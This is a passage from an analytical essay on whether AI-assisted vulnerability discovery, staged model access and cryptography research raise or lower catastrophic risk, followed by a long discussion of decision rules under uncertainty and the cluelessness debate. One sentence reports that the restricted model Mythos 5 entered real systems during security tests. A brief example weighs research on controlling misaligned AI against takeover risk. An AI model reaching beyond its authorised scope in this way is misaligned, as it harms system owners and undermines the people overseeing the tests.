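The defenders' discoveries are some evidence that attackers would have found the flaws anyway. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, but once researchers searched with AI, two groups reported the same cause on the same day. Rescorla thought this kind of overlap was rare. One case proves little, especially as both groups were connected to the same OpenAI programme and may have used similar models, but attackers can use similar models too. AI-assisted discovery therefore probably lowered the risk for owners who installed the repair quickly, though it may only have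 made the danger come sooner for those who can't install one.

Overlap also makes secrecy riskier. If attackers are likely to find the same flaw within weeks, maintainers can't safely spend 71 days repairing it in secret. They also have to decide whom to tell. PHP's maintainers sent the repair to large web hosts first, which protected many sites before the public announcement, but anyone who knows about a flaw could leak it. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking, telling 20 of them creates an 18% chance of a leak, and telling 100 creates a 63% chance.

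The defence also caused disruption. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and many websites shut down temporarily as a precaution. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. We can't tell from the lack of known break-ins, because the danger may have been small or the rush to install fixes may have worked.

### Giving defenders a head start

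Anthropic released its Mythos models only to selected defenders, and OpenAI did something similar with the security models in Patch the Planet. Such staged access is meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers have equally good tools.

In the timing example, if only defenders have AI, they finish on day 21 and attackers on day 40, so there is no exposure. But Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows that the advantage doesn't last. Suppose each side finds 10 flaws out of 100, and a new AI model raises the defenders' total to 60. The attackers' supply falls from nine zero days to four. Once attackers get an equally good model, their supply rises to 24, the same as if both sides had received it together. The lasting benefit is that owners have had time to install repairs for the 60 flaws defenders found.

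Staged access therefore works best for organisations that use the head start, and an owner who never installs repairs gains almost nothing. Defenders also have to find the flaws that matter. The PHP Foundation scanned PHP with a Mythos model earlier in 2026, but only the reports in August and September showed the full danger. Restricted models can also cause harm when defenders use them, as Mythos 5 did when it entered real systems during security tests.

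Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere, and a company that lets anyone download its model can't choose who uses it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the danger by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

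Removing such material also makes the model less useful for defence. This does little harm to companies that can use stronger restricted models, but it may hurt small organisations and volunteers who depend on free ones. Removal probably lowers risk on balance if most serious defenders have a better alternative and most attackers don't, but nobody has measured either share.

### Finding flaws before anyone depends on the software

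If a flaw is found before anyone has installed a program, there is no slow wait for users to install a fix, and attackers have nothing to break into. HAWK, which was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and cost about $100,000.

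Cryptographers measure this strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker must do. Cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. The website PostQuantum.com reports that the designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. Since nobody was relying on HAWK, the discovery almost certainly lowered risk. If the model had found the same weakness ten years after governments and banks adopted HAWK, it would have been much less clear whether the discovery raised or lowered risk.

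AI can also help prove that a program doesn't have certain flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs use). A computer can check every step of these proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this work with an earlier proof for the core of one operating system, which took experts 20 person-years.

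In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a proof removes flaws from the total, N, so neither side can find them. A proof is also of little use to an attacker, but it covers only the properties people chose to state. One of the results rules out memory errors only in certain test programs, and only for inputs up to a set size. Claude also had to repair some of the libraries before it could prove anything about them, and anyone still using an old version needs to install those repairs.

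### Should AI companies pause cryptography research?

Cryptography has the same timing problem on a longer scale, because replacing a standard can take years. According to Digg's summary of a December 2026 New York Times report, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

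The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

Her argument depends on how likely a hostile group is to find the same weakness. Suppose a widely used standard has a hidden weakness. If the companies continue their research, they find it now and the world replaces the standard within five years, but there is a 10% chance that the finding leaks in the meantime. If they pause, the standard stays in use for 15 years.

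| Chance per year that a hostile group finds the weakness itself | Chance it gets the weakness in time if research continues | If research pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12.2% | 7.2% |
| 3% | 22.7% | 36.7% |

A pause lowers the risk in the first case and raises it in the second. AI is improving quickly outside these two companies, which makes the second case more plausible than it was a few years ago. A short pause could still help if the companies used it to secure their findings and governments used it to start replacing weak standards. The NSA may also know more than the public about hostile groups' progress. But it has a conflict of interest, because it gathers intelligence as well as protecting government systems, and unrepaired weaknesses can help it gather that intelligence.

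### Short run and long run

The direction differs between kinds of systems and between periods:

| | Well-maintained systems | Neglected systems |
|---|---|---|
| Next few years | Probably lower risk, because owners install repairs before most attackers can use the flaws | Probably higher risk, because attacks arrive sooner and repairs late or never |
| Long run | Lower risk if defenders find most flaws and add few new ones | Higher risk unless owners replace the systems or make updates automatic |

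Even good maintainers may not benefit from defensive AI in the long run. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, defensive AI may eventually restore the balance, but attackers can also target it.

The two kinds of systems also affect each other. A well-run hospital may depend on a supplier with old equipment, and attackers can use neglected computers to attack others. The average effect across all computers may therefore be a poor guide to the probability of a catastrophe. A million break-ins at small websites would be expensive, but one at a power grid or a company that holds dangerous AI models could matter more. If such critical systems are well maintained, defensive AI may lower catastrophic risk even while ordinary crime rises. If they are old and hard to update, catastrophic risk could rise while ordinary crime falls.

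### Does this carry over to biology?

The reasoning about software flaws applies only partly to biology, and the part that applies is mostly pessimistic. Nobody can patch the human body as they would software, so finding a dangerous virus doesn't remove the danger. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers could therefore still use nearly every weakness they found, and defenders could never reach the stage where few remain.

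The nearest equivalent of a software repair is a vaccine, which is slow to test, manufacture and deliver. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. AI that shortens the design by a few days hardly changes the overall time. It could help much more by speeding up trials and manufacture, or by improving protection that works against many diseases, such as clean indoor air. Controls on access also matter more than they do in software. The experts surveyed about man-made epidemics expected compulsory screening of DNA orders and safeguards on AI models to remove most of the extra risk from AI.

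### What to measure

Researchers could learn whether AI built for defence raises or lowers risk in software by combining a few measurements. One is the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first successful attack. Counting attempted attacks is a poor substitute, since there were millions against PHP but hardly any known successes. Another is the share of systems that owners have repaired by the time of the first successful attack, which Censys tracks for PHP by version and country.

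Neither the speed of attackers nor the speed of repairs is enough by itself to measure exposure. Suppose a flaw affects a million servers, and the first working attack appears after five days, when owners have repaired 600,000. The other 400,000 stay open for another 30 days on average, which makes 12 million server-days of exposure. The next year, an attack on a similar flaw appears after only two days, but owners have already repaired 900,000 servers. The remaining 100,000 stay open for another 60 days on average, which makes 6 million server-days. Total exposure has halved, even though attackers are faster and the slowest owners are slower. Researchers should also publish separate figures for power, water and other essential services, because exposure there can rise while the total falls.

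Losses are the most direct measure, but they are hard to count. Victims may not know about a break-in or may not report it, and investigators often can't tell how attackers got in. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws, then withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm the connection.

It would also help to know how often attackers and defenders find the same flaw. Companies that run decoy servers could record the share of flaws that attackers used before any defender had reported them. If that share falls as defenders adopt AI, defenders are probably finding flaws first more often. Investigators would have to check whether attackers had found the flaws themselves or learned of them from a leak.

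All these figures could change for reasons other than defensive AI, such as better detection or a war. A programme like Patch the Planet could account for this if it had more suitable applicants than places. It could choose by lottery which software projects got early access to a restricted model, then compare attacks, repair times and losses in the two groups over the following year. This would estimate how early access affected the projects, but would miss any harm to other people's software if the model or its findings leaked.

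## What should be done while the direction stays unknown?

Governments and companies often have to decide on a measure before anyone knows whether it raises or lowers catastrophic risk. They may be able to learn more first, or to redesign the measure to do less damage if it backfires. If they can do neither, they still have to choose. Several rules exist for such choices, but since 2025 philosophers and others have argued over whether anyone can have a good reason to prefer one far-reaching action to another.

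### What is it worth to find out?

Take again the measure that has a 60% chance of cutting the probability of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by 2. On average it raises the risk by 0.2 points, so a decision-maker who knows nothing more should leave it alone, which changes the risk by zero. If they could learn the direction for certain before deciding, they would take the measure only when it helps:

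0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.6 points.

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when we learn something before making it. Here, knowing the direction for certain would lower risk by an average of 0.6 points.

Real evidence is less reliable. A test that is right 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, has four possible results:

| Truth | Test result | Chance | Decision | Change in risk |
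|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | "Helps" | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | Take it | −1 |
| Harms | "Helps" | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | Take it | +2 |
| Helps | "Harms" | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | Leave it | 0 |
| Harms | "Harms" | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | Leave it | 0 |

The average change is 0.48 × (−1) + 0.08 × 2 = −0.32, so the test is worth 0.32 points. If the test is right with probability a, its value is

0.6a − 0.8(1 − a) = 1.4a − 0.8,

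which falls to zero when a is about 57%. A test that is right 55% of the time is worthless here, however cheap it is, because the measure would still raise the risk on average after a good result. This is how the value of information differs from the informativeness of a forecasting question, which depends on how far the answer would move a belief. An answer can move a belief a long way without changing what anyone should do.

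### When does waiting cost more than it teaches?

In this example, waiting loses only the money spent on the research, because nobody should take the measure without the test. When the measure already looks worthwhile, waiting also gives up the benefit expected from acting now. If the possible harm is 1 point instead of 2, taking the measure now lowers the risk by 0.2 points on average. Waiting for the 80% test and then acting on it lowers the risk by an average of 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.4 points, but only if the measure works as well later as it would now. If the delay would remove more than half of the measure's effect, for example because the catastrophe may happen first, acting without the test is better.

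A measure that is easy to reverse, such as a limit on computing power, avoids this dilemma because a government can adopt it, study it and lift it if the results are bad. This approach doesn't work for publishing a discovery, which nobody can undo.

Research can also cause the harm it is meant to investigate. DEEP VZN, the cancelled programme to collect animal viruses, was itself research. In the example above, a study that raised the risk by more than 0.32 points would do more harm than its result was worth.

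Small, reversible trials look like the obvious way to learn, but an effect can change direction with scale. In an invented case, a programme's benefit grows in proportion to its size, while its harm grows with the square of its size, perhaps because a rival country reacts only to large programmes. At a fraction s of full size, it changes the risk by −s + 2s² points:

| Size of programme | Change in risk |
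|---|---|
| 10% | −0.08 points |
| 25% | −0.125 points |
| 50% | 0 |
| 100% | +1 point |

Someone who saw only the 10% trial would expect the full programme to cut the risk by 0.8 points. A second trial at 20% would cast doubt on that estimate, because it would cut the risk by 0.12 points rather than the expected 0.16. In practice, researchers would have to look for the same pattern in something they can observe, such as near misses.

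A short trial can mislead too. Putting out every forest fire for one summer reduces the damage that summer, but doing so for decades may leave enough dead wood on the ground to feed a much larger fire. A trial can also make a good measure look useless. If one company screens orders for dangerous DNA, a malicious customer can go to another, so screening may do little until every company adopts it.

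### Changing the measure

Graham and Wiener's book *Risk vs. Risk* recommends looking for "risk-superior" moves, which reduce both the target risk and the countervailing risk, as the "smart" airbag does. In software, proving that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw is risk-superior to searching for such flaws, because the proof leaves attackers none to find.

Officials may miss these options because no one is responsible for both risks. In *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996) gives the example of nuclear power. Strict safety rules make it more expensive, which leads to more coal use and therefore more acid rain. But one US agency regulates nuclear plants and another regulates air pollution, so neither can weigh the two dangers against each other. Sunstein wanted Congress to require agencies to consider such side effects and minimise the net risk.

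If there is no way to reduce both risks, it may be possible to add a safeguard that reduces the harm without reducing the benefit. In the running example, cutting the possible harm by a quarter, from 2 points to 1.5, makes the measure break even, and any larger cut makes it protective on average. If the safeguard also reduces the benefit by a fifth, it has to remove more than 40% of the harm. A virus-hunting programme could give its field workers better protective equipment and test their blood, neither of which would stop it from finding viruses. Withholding the details of dangerous viruses would be less clear-cut, because it might also slow vaccine work.

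A safeguard can have side effects. Oestrogen taken alone after the menopause can cause womb cancer, so doctors added progestin to prevent it. In the large 2002 trial, women who took both hormones had more breast cancer than women on a placebo. A parallel trial of oestrogen alone, in women whose wombs had been removed, found no such increase.

### Three rules for choosing

Some decisions can't wait, and some measures can't be improved. Three common rules give different answers, depending on how large the possible harm is:

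- **Expected value:** take the measure if it lowers the risk on average.
- **Minimax regret:** for each option, work out how much worse it could turn out than the best choice in hindsight, then pick the option for which this figure is smallest.
- **Strict precaution:** do not take a measure that might make a catastrophe more likely.

If the possible harm is 2 points, someone who takes the measure may regret it by 2 points, and someone who leaves it alone may regret it by 1, the benefit they missed. Minimax regret therefore favours leaving it alone. The table keeps the 60% chance of a 1-point benefit and varies the harm:

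| Possible harm | Expected value | Minimax regret | Strict precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Leave it | Leave it | Leave it |
| 1.2 points | Take it | Leave it | Leave it |
| 0.8 points | Take it | Take it | Leave it |

Minimax regret also favours partial measures. If a measure could lower the risk by 1 point or raise it by 2, and its effects are proportional to its size, taking a third of it limits the regret to two-thirds of a point either way. But taking that third still raises the risk by about 0.07 points on average.

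Minimax regret is flawed because it ignores probabilities. If the chance of harm in the middle row were 1% instead of 40%, the measure would almost certainly cut the risk by a full point, yet minimax regret would still favour not adopting it. The rule makes sense only for someone who has no idea how likely the harm is. Anyone who can estimate that likelihood, even roughly, can use expected value instead, but the result is only as reliable as the probabilities.

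### Does precaution forbid everything?

A deeper problem with strict precaution, as Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, is that it forbids both acting and not acting, because either can create a risk of serious harm. People think the principle gives guidance only because they notice some of these risks and overlook others.

In the running example, strict precaution forbids adopting the measure, because it might raise the risk by 2 points. If the measure is already in force, strict precaution also forbids repealing it, because repeal has a 60% chance of raising the risk by 1 point. The two situations differ only in where they start, so the rule preserves whatever people are already doing.

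The precautionary principle has other versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration warns against using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection of the environment, which favours taking a protective measure. Another version requires the people who propose a new activity to show that it is safe, which favours blocking a measure that might backfire. In the dispute over virus hunting, each side could quote the version that supported its position.

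Defenders of precaution can reply that the status quo deserves some trust because people have survived it. That argument is good for natural dangers, which humanity has lived with for a very long time, but much weaker for AI, because leaving AI development alone doesn't keep the world as it is. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle, that a government should eliminate the worst possible outcome when nobody can estimate the probabilities of the catastrophes it faces. But this doesn't help if that outcome could happen with or without the measure.

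### When one optimist is enough

So far we have assumed a single decision-maker. But often many people could each take a step independently, and only one of them has to act for it to happen. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who are working on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

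When each member of a group decides independently whether to act, the one who acts is the most optimistic, and that member's estimate is probably too optimistic. If publishing something would raise the risk, and each laboratory able to publish it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance of publication is 10% with one laboratory, 41% with five and 88% with 20. If the five laboratories agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance would fall below 1%.

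The error can also be large. If the true effect is a rise of 0.2 points and five people's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the most optimistic of the five will on average expect a cut of nearly a full point. Someone who finds they are the only one willing to act should therefore suspect their own estimate, even if they can't find a mistake in it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that people in this position should give weight to the others' judgement, by talking to them, voting or deferring to the group. This works only if the others' errors are at least partly independent, so a vote won't help if all five laboratories rely on the same mistaken study.

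The opposite problem arises when any member of a group can block a measure. If the measure is useful and each of five members has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is again a 41% chance that someone blocks it. In that case, a lone objector should hesitate. Before people decide how much to defer, they need to know whether one person can start a measure alone or block it alone.

### The argument from unawareness

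All these calculations need probabilities, or at least a list of possible outcomes. In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argued that nobody has either in a usable form for far-reaching actions.

He represents beliefs with imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single numbers. An analyst might be unable to defend a 60% chance that the measure helps, and be willing to say only that it is between 50% and 80%. If p is the chance that it helps, the average change in risk is

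−p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p,

which runs from a rise of 0.5 points to a cut of 0.4. This whole range is the measure's imprecise expected value. It doesn't mean that the analyst believes in a true value somewhere inside it that more thought would reveal. It means that the evidence doesn't favour one value over the others.

Under a rule called maximality, a person should prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good on every probability in the range and better on at least one. Neither taking the measure nor leaving it meets this condition here. The options are not tied, because a guaranteed extra benefit of 0.1 points would break a tie. Here it would only shift the range of effects to between +0.4 and −0.5, and the options would still be incomparable.

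DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sums up the argument in three premises. They concern impartial altruism, the aim of doing what is best for everyone affected, however distant in space or time:

1. To be justified in preferring action A to action B on these grounds, people need reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, who could weigh up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
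2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason, and the two expected values are incomparable.
3. People's understanding of the consequences of any real pair of actions is that coarse.

He concludes that impartial altruism doesn't justify preferring any action to any other. People can still have other reasons for what they do, such as honesty or compassion for someone nearby, so his conclusion doesn't mean that nothing matters.

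The case for the second premise is that a precise number would be arbitrary, because there may be reasons for a higher figure and reasons for a lower one, with no principled way to weigh them. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves called this predicament complex cluelessness.

The third premise rests on unawareness. People can describe the distant future only in broad categories, such as "AI takes over", and each covers a huge variety of worlds, some far better than others. They also haven't thought of every possibility, and the ones they have thought of are a biased sample, because people notice what interests them or their friends. The record is discouraging too, since early warnings about dangerous AI seemed clearly useful but may have helped inspire the founding of the companies now building it.

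DiGiovanni thinks people can still make everyday choices. For example, they know enough about how food works, and have eaten enough sandwiches, to be confident that the next one won't kill them.

He works through the example of research on controlling AI systems with bad goals. Under one set of guesses, the research cuts the chance that rogue AI shapes the future by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that benevolent humans do so by 1 point, and its overall value is +0.0058. If he changes only his guess about how good the benevolent humans' future would be, from 2 to 0.2 on his scale, the value becomes −0.0122. He considers both guesses defensible.

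In both versions, though, the research reduces the chance of an AI takeover by the same 2 points. The sign changes because of doubts about how much better a human future would be, which don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a measure prevents a specified catastrophe. That person still has to consider DiGiovanni's doubts about the 2-point reduction. His full range for the effect on a takeover runs from a 2-point reduction to a 1-point increase, because the research might speed up AI development or make companies complacent.

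### Acting on a best guess

The argument drew many replies, especially in August 2026, when the EA Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can, ran an essay competition about it. The forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the entries selected for publication.

Michael Dickens defended acting on a best guess. He argued that unawareness of possible outcomes affects every decision. People eat sandwiches even though they can't put a strict limit on the chance that one is dangerous in some way they have never imagined. Forecasting gets steadily harder from dice to geopolitics to the far future, and he saw no point at which best guesses stop being legitimate. He added that a belief can be reasonable before anyone can explain why, as when mathematicians correctly sense that a conjecture is true long before they can prove it.

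DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree but still matters. Imprecision is harmless if every value in the range leads to the same decision, as it does with the sandwich. This is a reasonable test, and analysts who calculate a break-even value already use it. The dispute is about how wide the ranges are. Jim Buhler, another entrant, suggested starting with an easy case, such as a button that is certain to kill everyone, and adding one complication at a time until the answer is no longer clear. A character in his story gives up well before reaching any choice people actually face, but admits she can't say exactly where the answer stops being clear.

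Dickens also argued that unknown effects cancel out on average. If someone had two hidden piles of objects, Dickens would expect neither to be heavier, so even slight evidence would change his judgement. DiGiovanni gives the counterexample of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which nearly 34,000 people had signed. He doubts that another 6,000 signatures should settle the matter for someone who has no idea whether a pause would lower the risk. They would settle it if the reasons on each side had balanced exactly. Dickens thinks that he would have learned something from the extra signatures.

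When people know nothing about certain effects, they can sensibly assume that those effects cancel out. That assumption is harder to defend when they have substantial evidence on both sides and don't know how to weigh it, as is usually the case with the measures in dispute here.

A reader of *Cluelessness* cited another argument for precise probabilities, by the philosopher Adam Elga. It involves two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But someone who can only narrow the probability to between 10% and 80% could find each bet incomparable with refusing it, and so turn down both. DiGiovanni answers similar arguments by saying that such a person can look ahead and choose the combination that avoids a sure loss, since their preferences don't forbid it.

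Another reader proposed that, as a wager, people act as if the argument is wrong, because if it is right, it doesn't matter which action they choose. This would work for someone who cared only about total consequences. Most people have other reasons too, and should act on those if impartial altruism gives no guidance.

### Thinking until the answer settles

Ben West suggested that people are often unaware of a consideration only because they haven't finished thinking. They may already know all the relevant facts but not have worked out what follows from them. On this view, they can estimate how much further thought is likely to change their minds.

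Let v be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let R be the average squared distance by which further thought would move that estimate. If people can't predict which way they will move, a standard inequality gives

chance that the sign eventually flips ≤ R / (R + v²).

If the estimated benefit is 0.2 points and further thought typically moves the estimate by 0.4 points, the limit is 80%, which is not very reassuring. If further thought typically moves the estimate by only 0.1 points, the limit is 20%. Chess programs do something similar. Stockfish, for example, keeps searching while its choice of best move keeps changing, and stops once the choice has been stable for a while.

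The method depends on knowing R, and people can estimate R from their past changes of mind only if they tend to think of the most important considerations early. They didn't in Bostrom's ladder about nanotechnology funding, where one step after another reversed the conclusion. Chess also has fixed rules, and programmers have tuned the stopping rule over many games, whereas nobody has a record of how plans for the far future turned out.

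West accepts that the limit applies only to where a person's own reasoning would end up, which could still be wrong. He also thinks the most convincing examples of reversed conclusions came from facts that nobody knew at the time and that no amount of thinking would have supplied. His proposal is most useful as a stopping rule for analysts, who should keep working if the estimated direction of a measure has flipped twice in the past month.

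### Leaving out what nobody can judge

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) proposes "bracketing", which means setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In its main example, a donor can pay for nets that protect a child from malaria, worth 10 units, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future generations will be worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys the nets, because saving lives affects population growth. The total expected value is therefore 6 for the wish and anywhere from −60 to 15 for the nets, so the two are incomparable. If the donor brackets future generations, the nets are better, because they are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1.

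The details matter, because a simple version of the idea can go badly wrong. Here nobody knows anything about the probability of some event:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Option B has the higher total whatever happens, but it is unclear which option is better for Person 2 or for Person 3. "Bottom-up" bracketing leaves out each person for whom this is unclear, so it considers only Person 1 and favours A. "Top-down" bracketing uses the largest groups for which the comparison is clear, here all three people together, and favours B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. Both versions can rank three options in a circle, and the paper adds a rule for sequences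 of choices that stops anyone from exploiting this.

One of the winning essays of 2026 nevertheless defended the bottom-up version, arguing that reasons to help come from individual people, so a mere total should not override Person 1's interests. One judge thought this made the bottom-up version more plausible but doubted that it would give much guidance. Malaria nets will be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows whether the good outweighs the bad.

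Bracketing is a poor fit for measures against catastrophes. The people a virus-hunting programme might save from a pandemic are the same people it might kill by causing one. If the direction is unknown, bracketing removes the pandemic from the calculation and leaves only the clear effects, such as the cost and the danger to field workers. It would therefore favour cancelling DEEP VZN, but for reasons almost unrelated to pandemics. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Bracketing Cluelessness* adds that people may be too unaware even of near-term effects to compare them, in which case bracketing would remove those too.

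### Is unanimity too strict?

Other critics accept imprecise probabilities but reject DiGiovanni's conclusion. Elliott Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, argues that maximality itself justifies some preferences. For example, one measure might cut the risk by 1 point if the main danger is AI escaping control and do nothing if it is misuse by people. A second might do the reverse, and a compromise might cut the risk by 0.4 points in either case. Someone with no idea which danger is greater cannot rank the three. But tossing a coin between the first two measures cuts the risk by 0.5 points on average, whichever danger is greater, so it beats the compromise on every probability.

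The argument shows that "no preference is ever justified" is too strong, at least if choosing by coin toss is allowed. It is less useful in practice. Thornley had suggested identifying options like the compromise by comparing them with slight variations, but after a reader's objection he conceded that the method doesn't rule options out. One of the competition's judges also pointed out that, oddly, the person again has no reason to prefer the chosen measure to the compromise as soon as the coin has landed.

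Magnus Vinding objects that maximality is too sensitive to small changes. In the running example, if the chance that the measure helps lies between 50% and 66%, every value in the range favours leaving it alone. If the upper end moves to 67%, maximality no longer favours either option. Vinding proposes using degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. With a range of 50% to 80%, the midpoint for taking the measure is a rise of 0.05 points and the half-width is 0.45, while leaving it alone is exactly zero. The preference for leaving it alone is therefore 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11, where 1 would mean that the range only just excludes the opposite answer. This describes the analyst's position better than calling the options incomparable. But the result depends on exactly where the range begins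 and ends, and one of the judges doubted that anyone can specify those limits.

### Where the dispute stands

Aldred (2026) reports in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges' minds were "not significantly changed". The judges awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld one of up to $50,000, which remains open. Their verdict is only weak evidence for the argument, because two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of the bracketing paper.

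DiGiovanni points out that critics who reject different premises should also act differently. Those who accept bracketing should probably work on near-term problems. Those who believe in best guesses can't ignore strange and speculative considerations, and should count as many of them as possible and look for the option that comes out best. Those who think the argument doesn't apply to cautious steps, such as saving money until more is known, should take those steps instead of pursuing the popular projects. Herlitz (2019), in *Cluelessness and rational choice*, had already suggested a middle position, in which altruists accept that their principles only partly determine what they ought to do.

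Even the advice to learn first is open to dispute, because research also has unknown distant effects. *The Learning Trap*, another entry, used simulations to test whether agents that act on their best guesses do better than agents that stick to the status quo when options are incomparable. According to a reply, exploring first and acting later is the better strategy if there is enough time, but nobody knows how much time there is or how much harm the exploring might do.

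DiGiovanni's argument still stands as a claim about the total consequences of an action for all time. His critics have shown that his conclusion is too sweeping in some artificial cases, but none has shown how to narrow the ranges in a real case. The argument is weaker for a question about one specified catastrophe in the next few decades. Some measures, such as cutting off a hacking test from the internet when the test doesn't need it, change risk in the same direction across any reasonable range. An analyst will reach the same conclusion about the direction of these measures with either a range or a best guess.

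The two sides disagree about measures whose range includes the break-even value. Someone who acts on a best guess will still use the average to decide whether to take such a measure. In DiGiovanni's view, the estimate gives no reason to take or reject it, and the decision should depend on other things, such as the cost, promises already made, or who would bear the harm.
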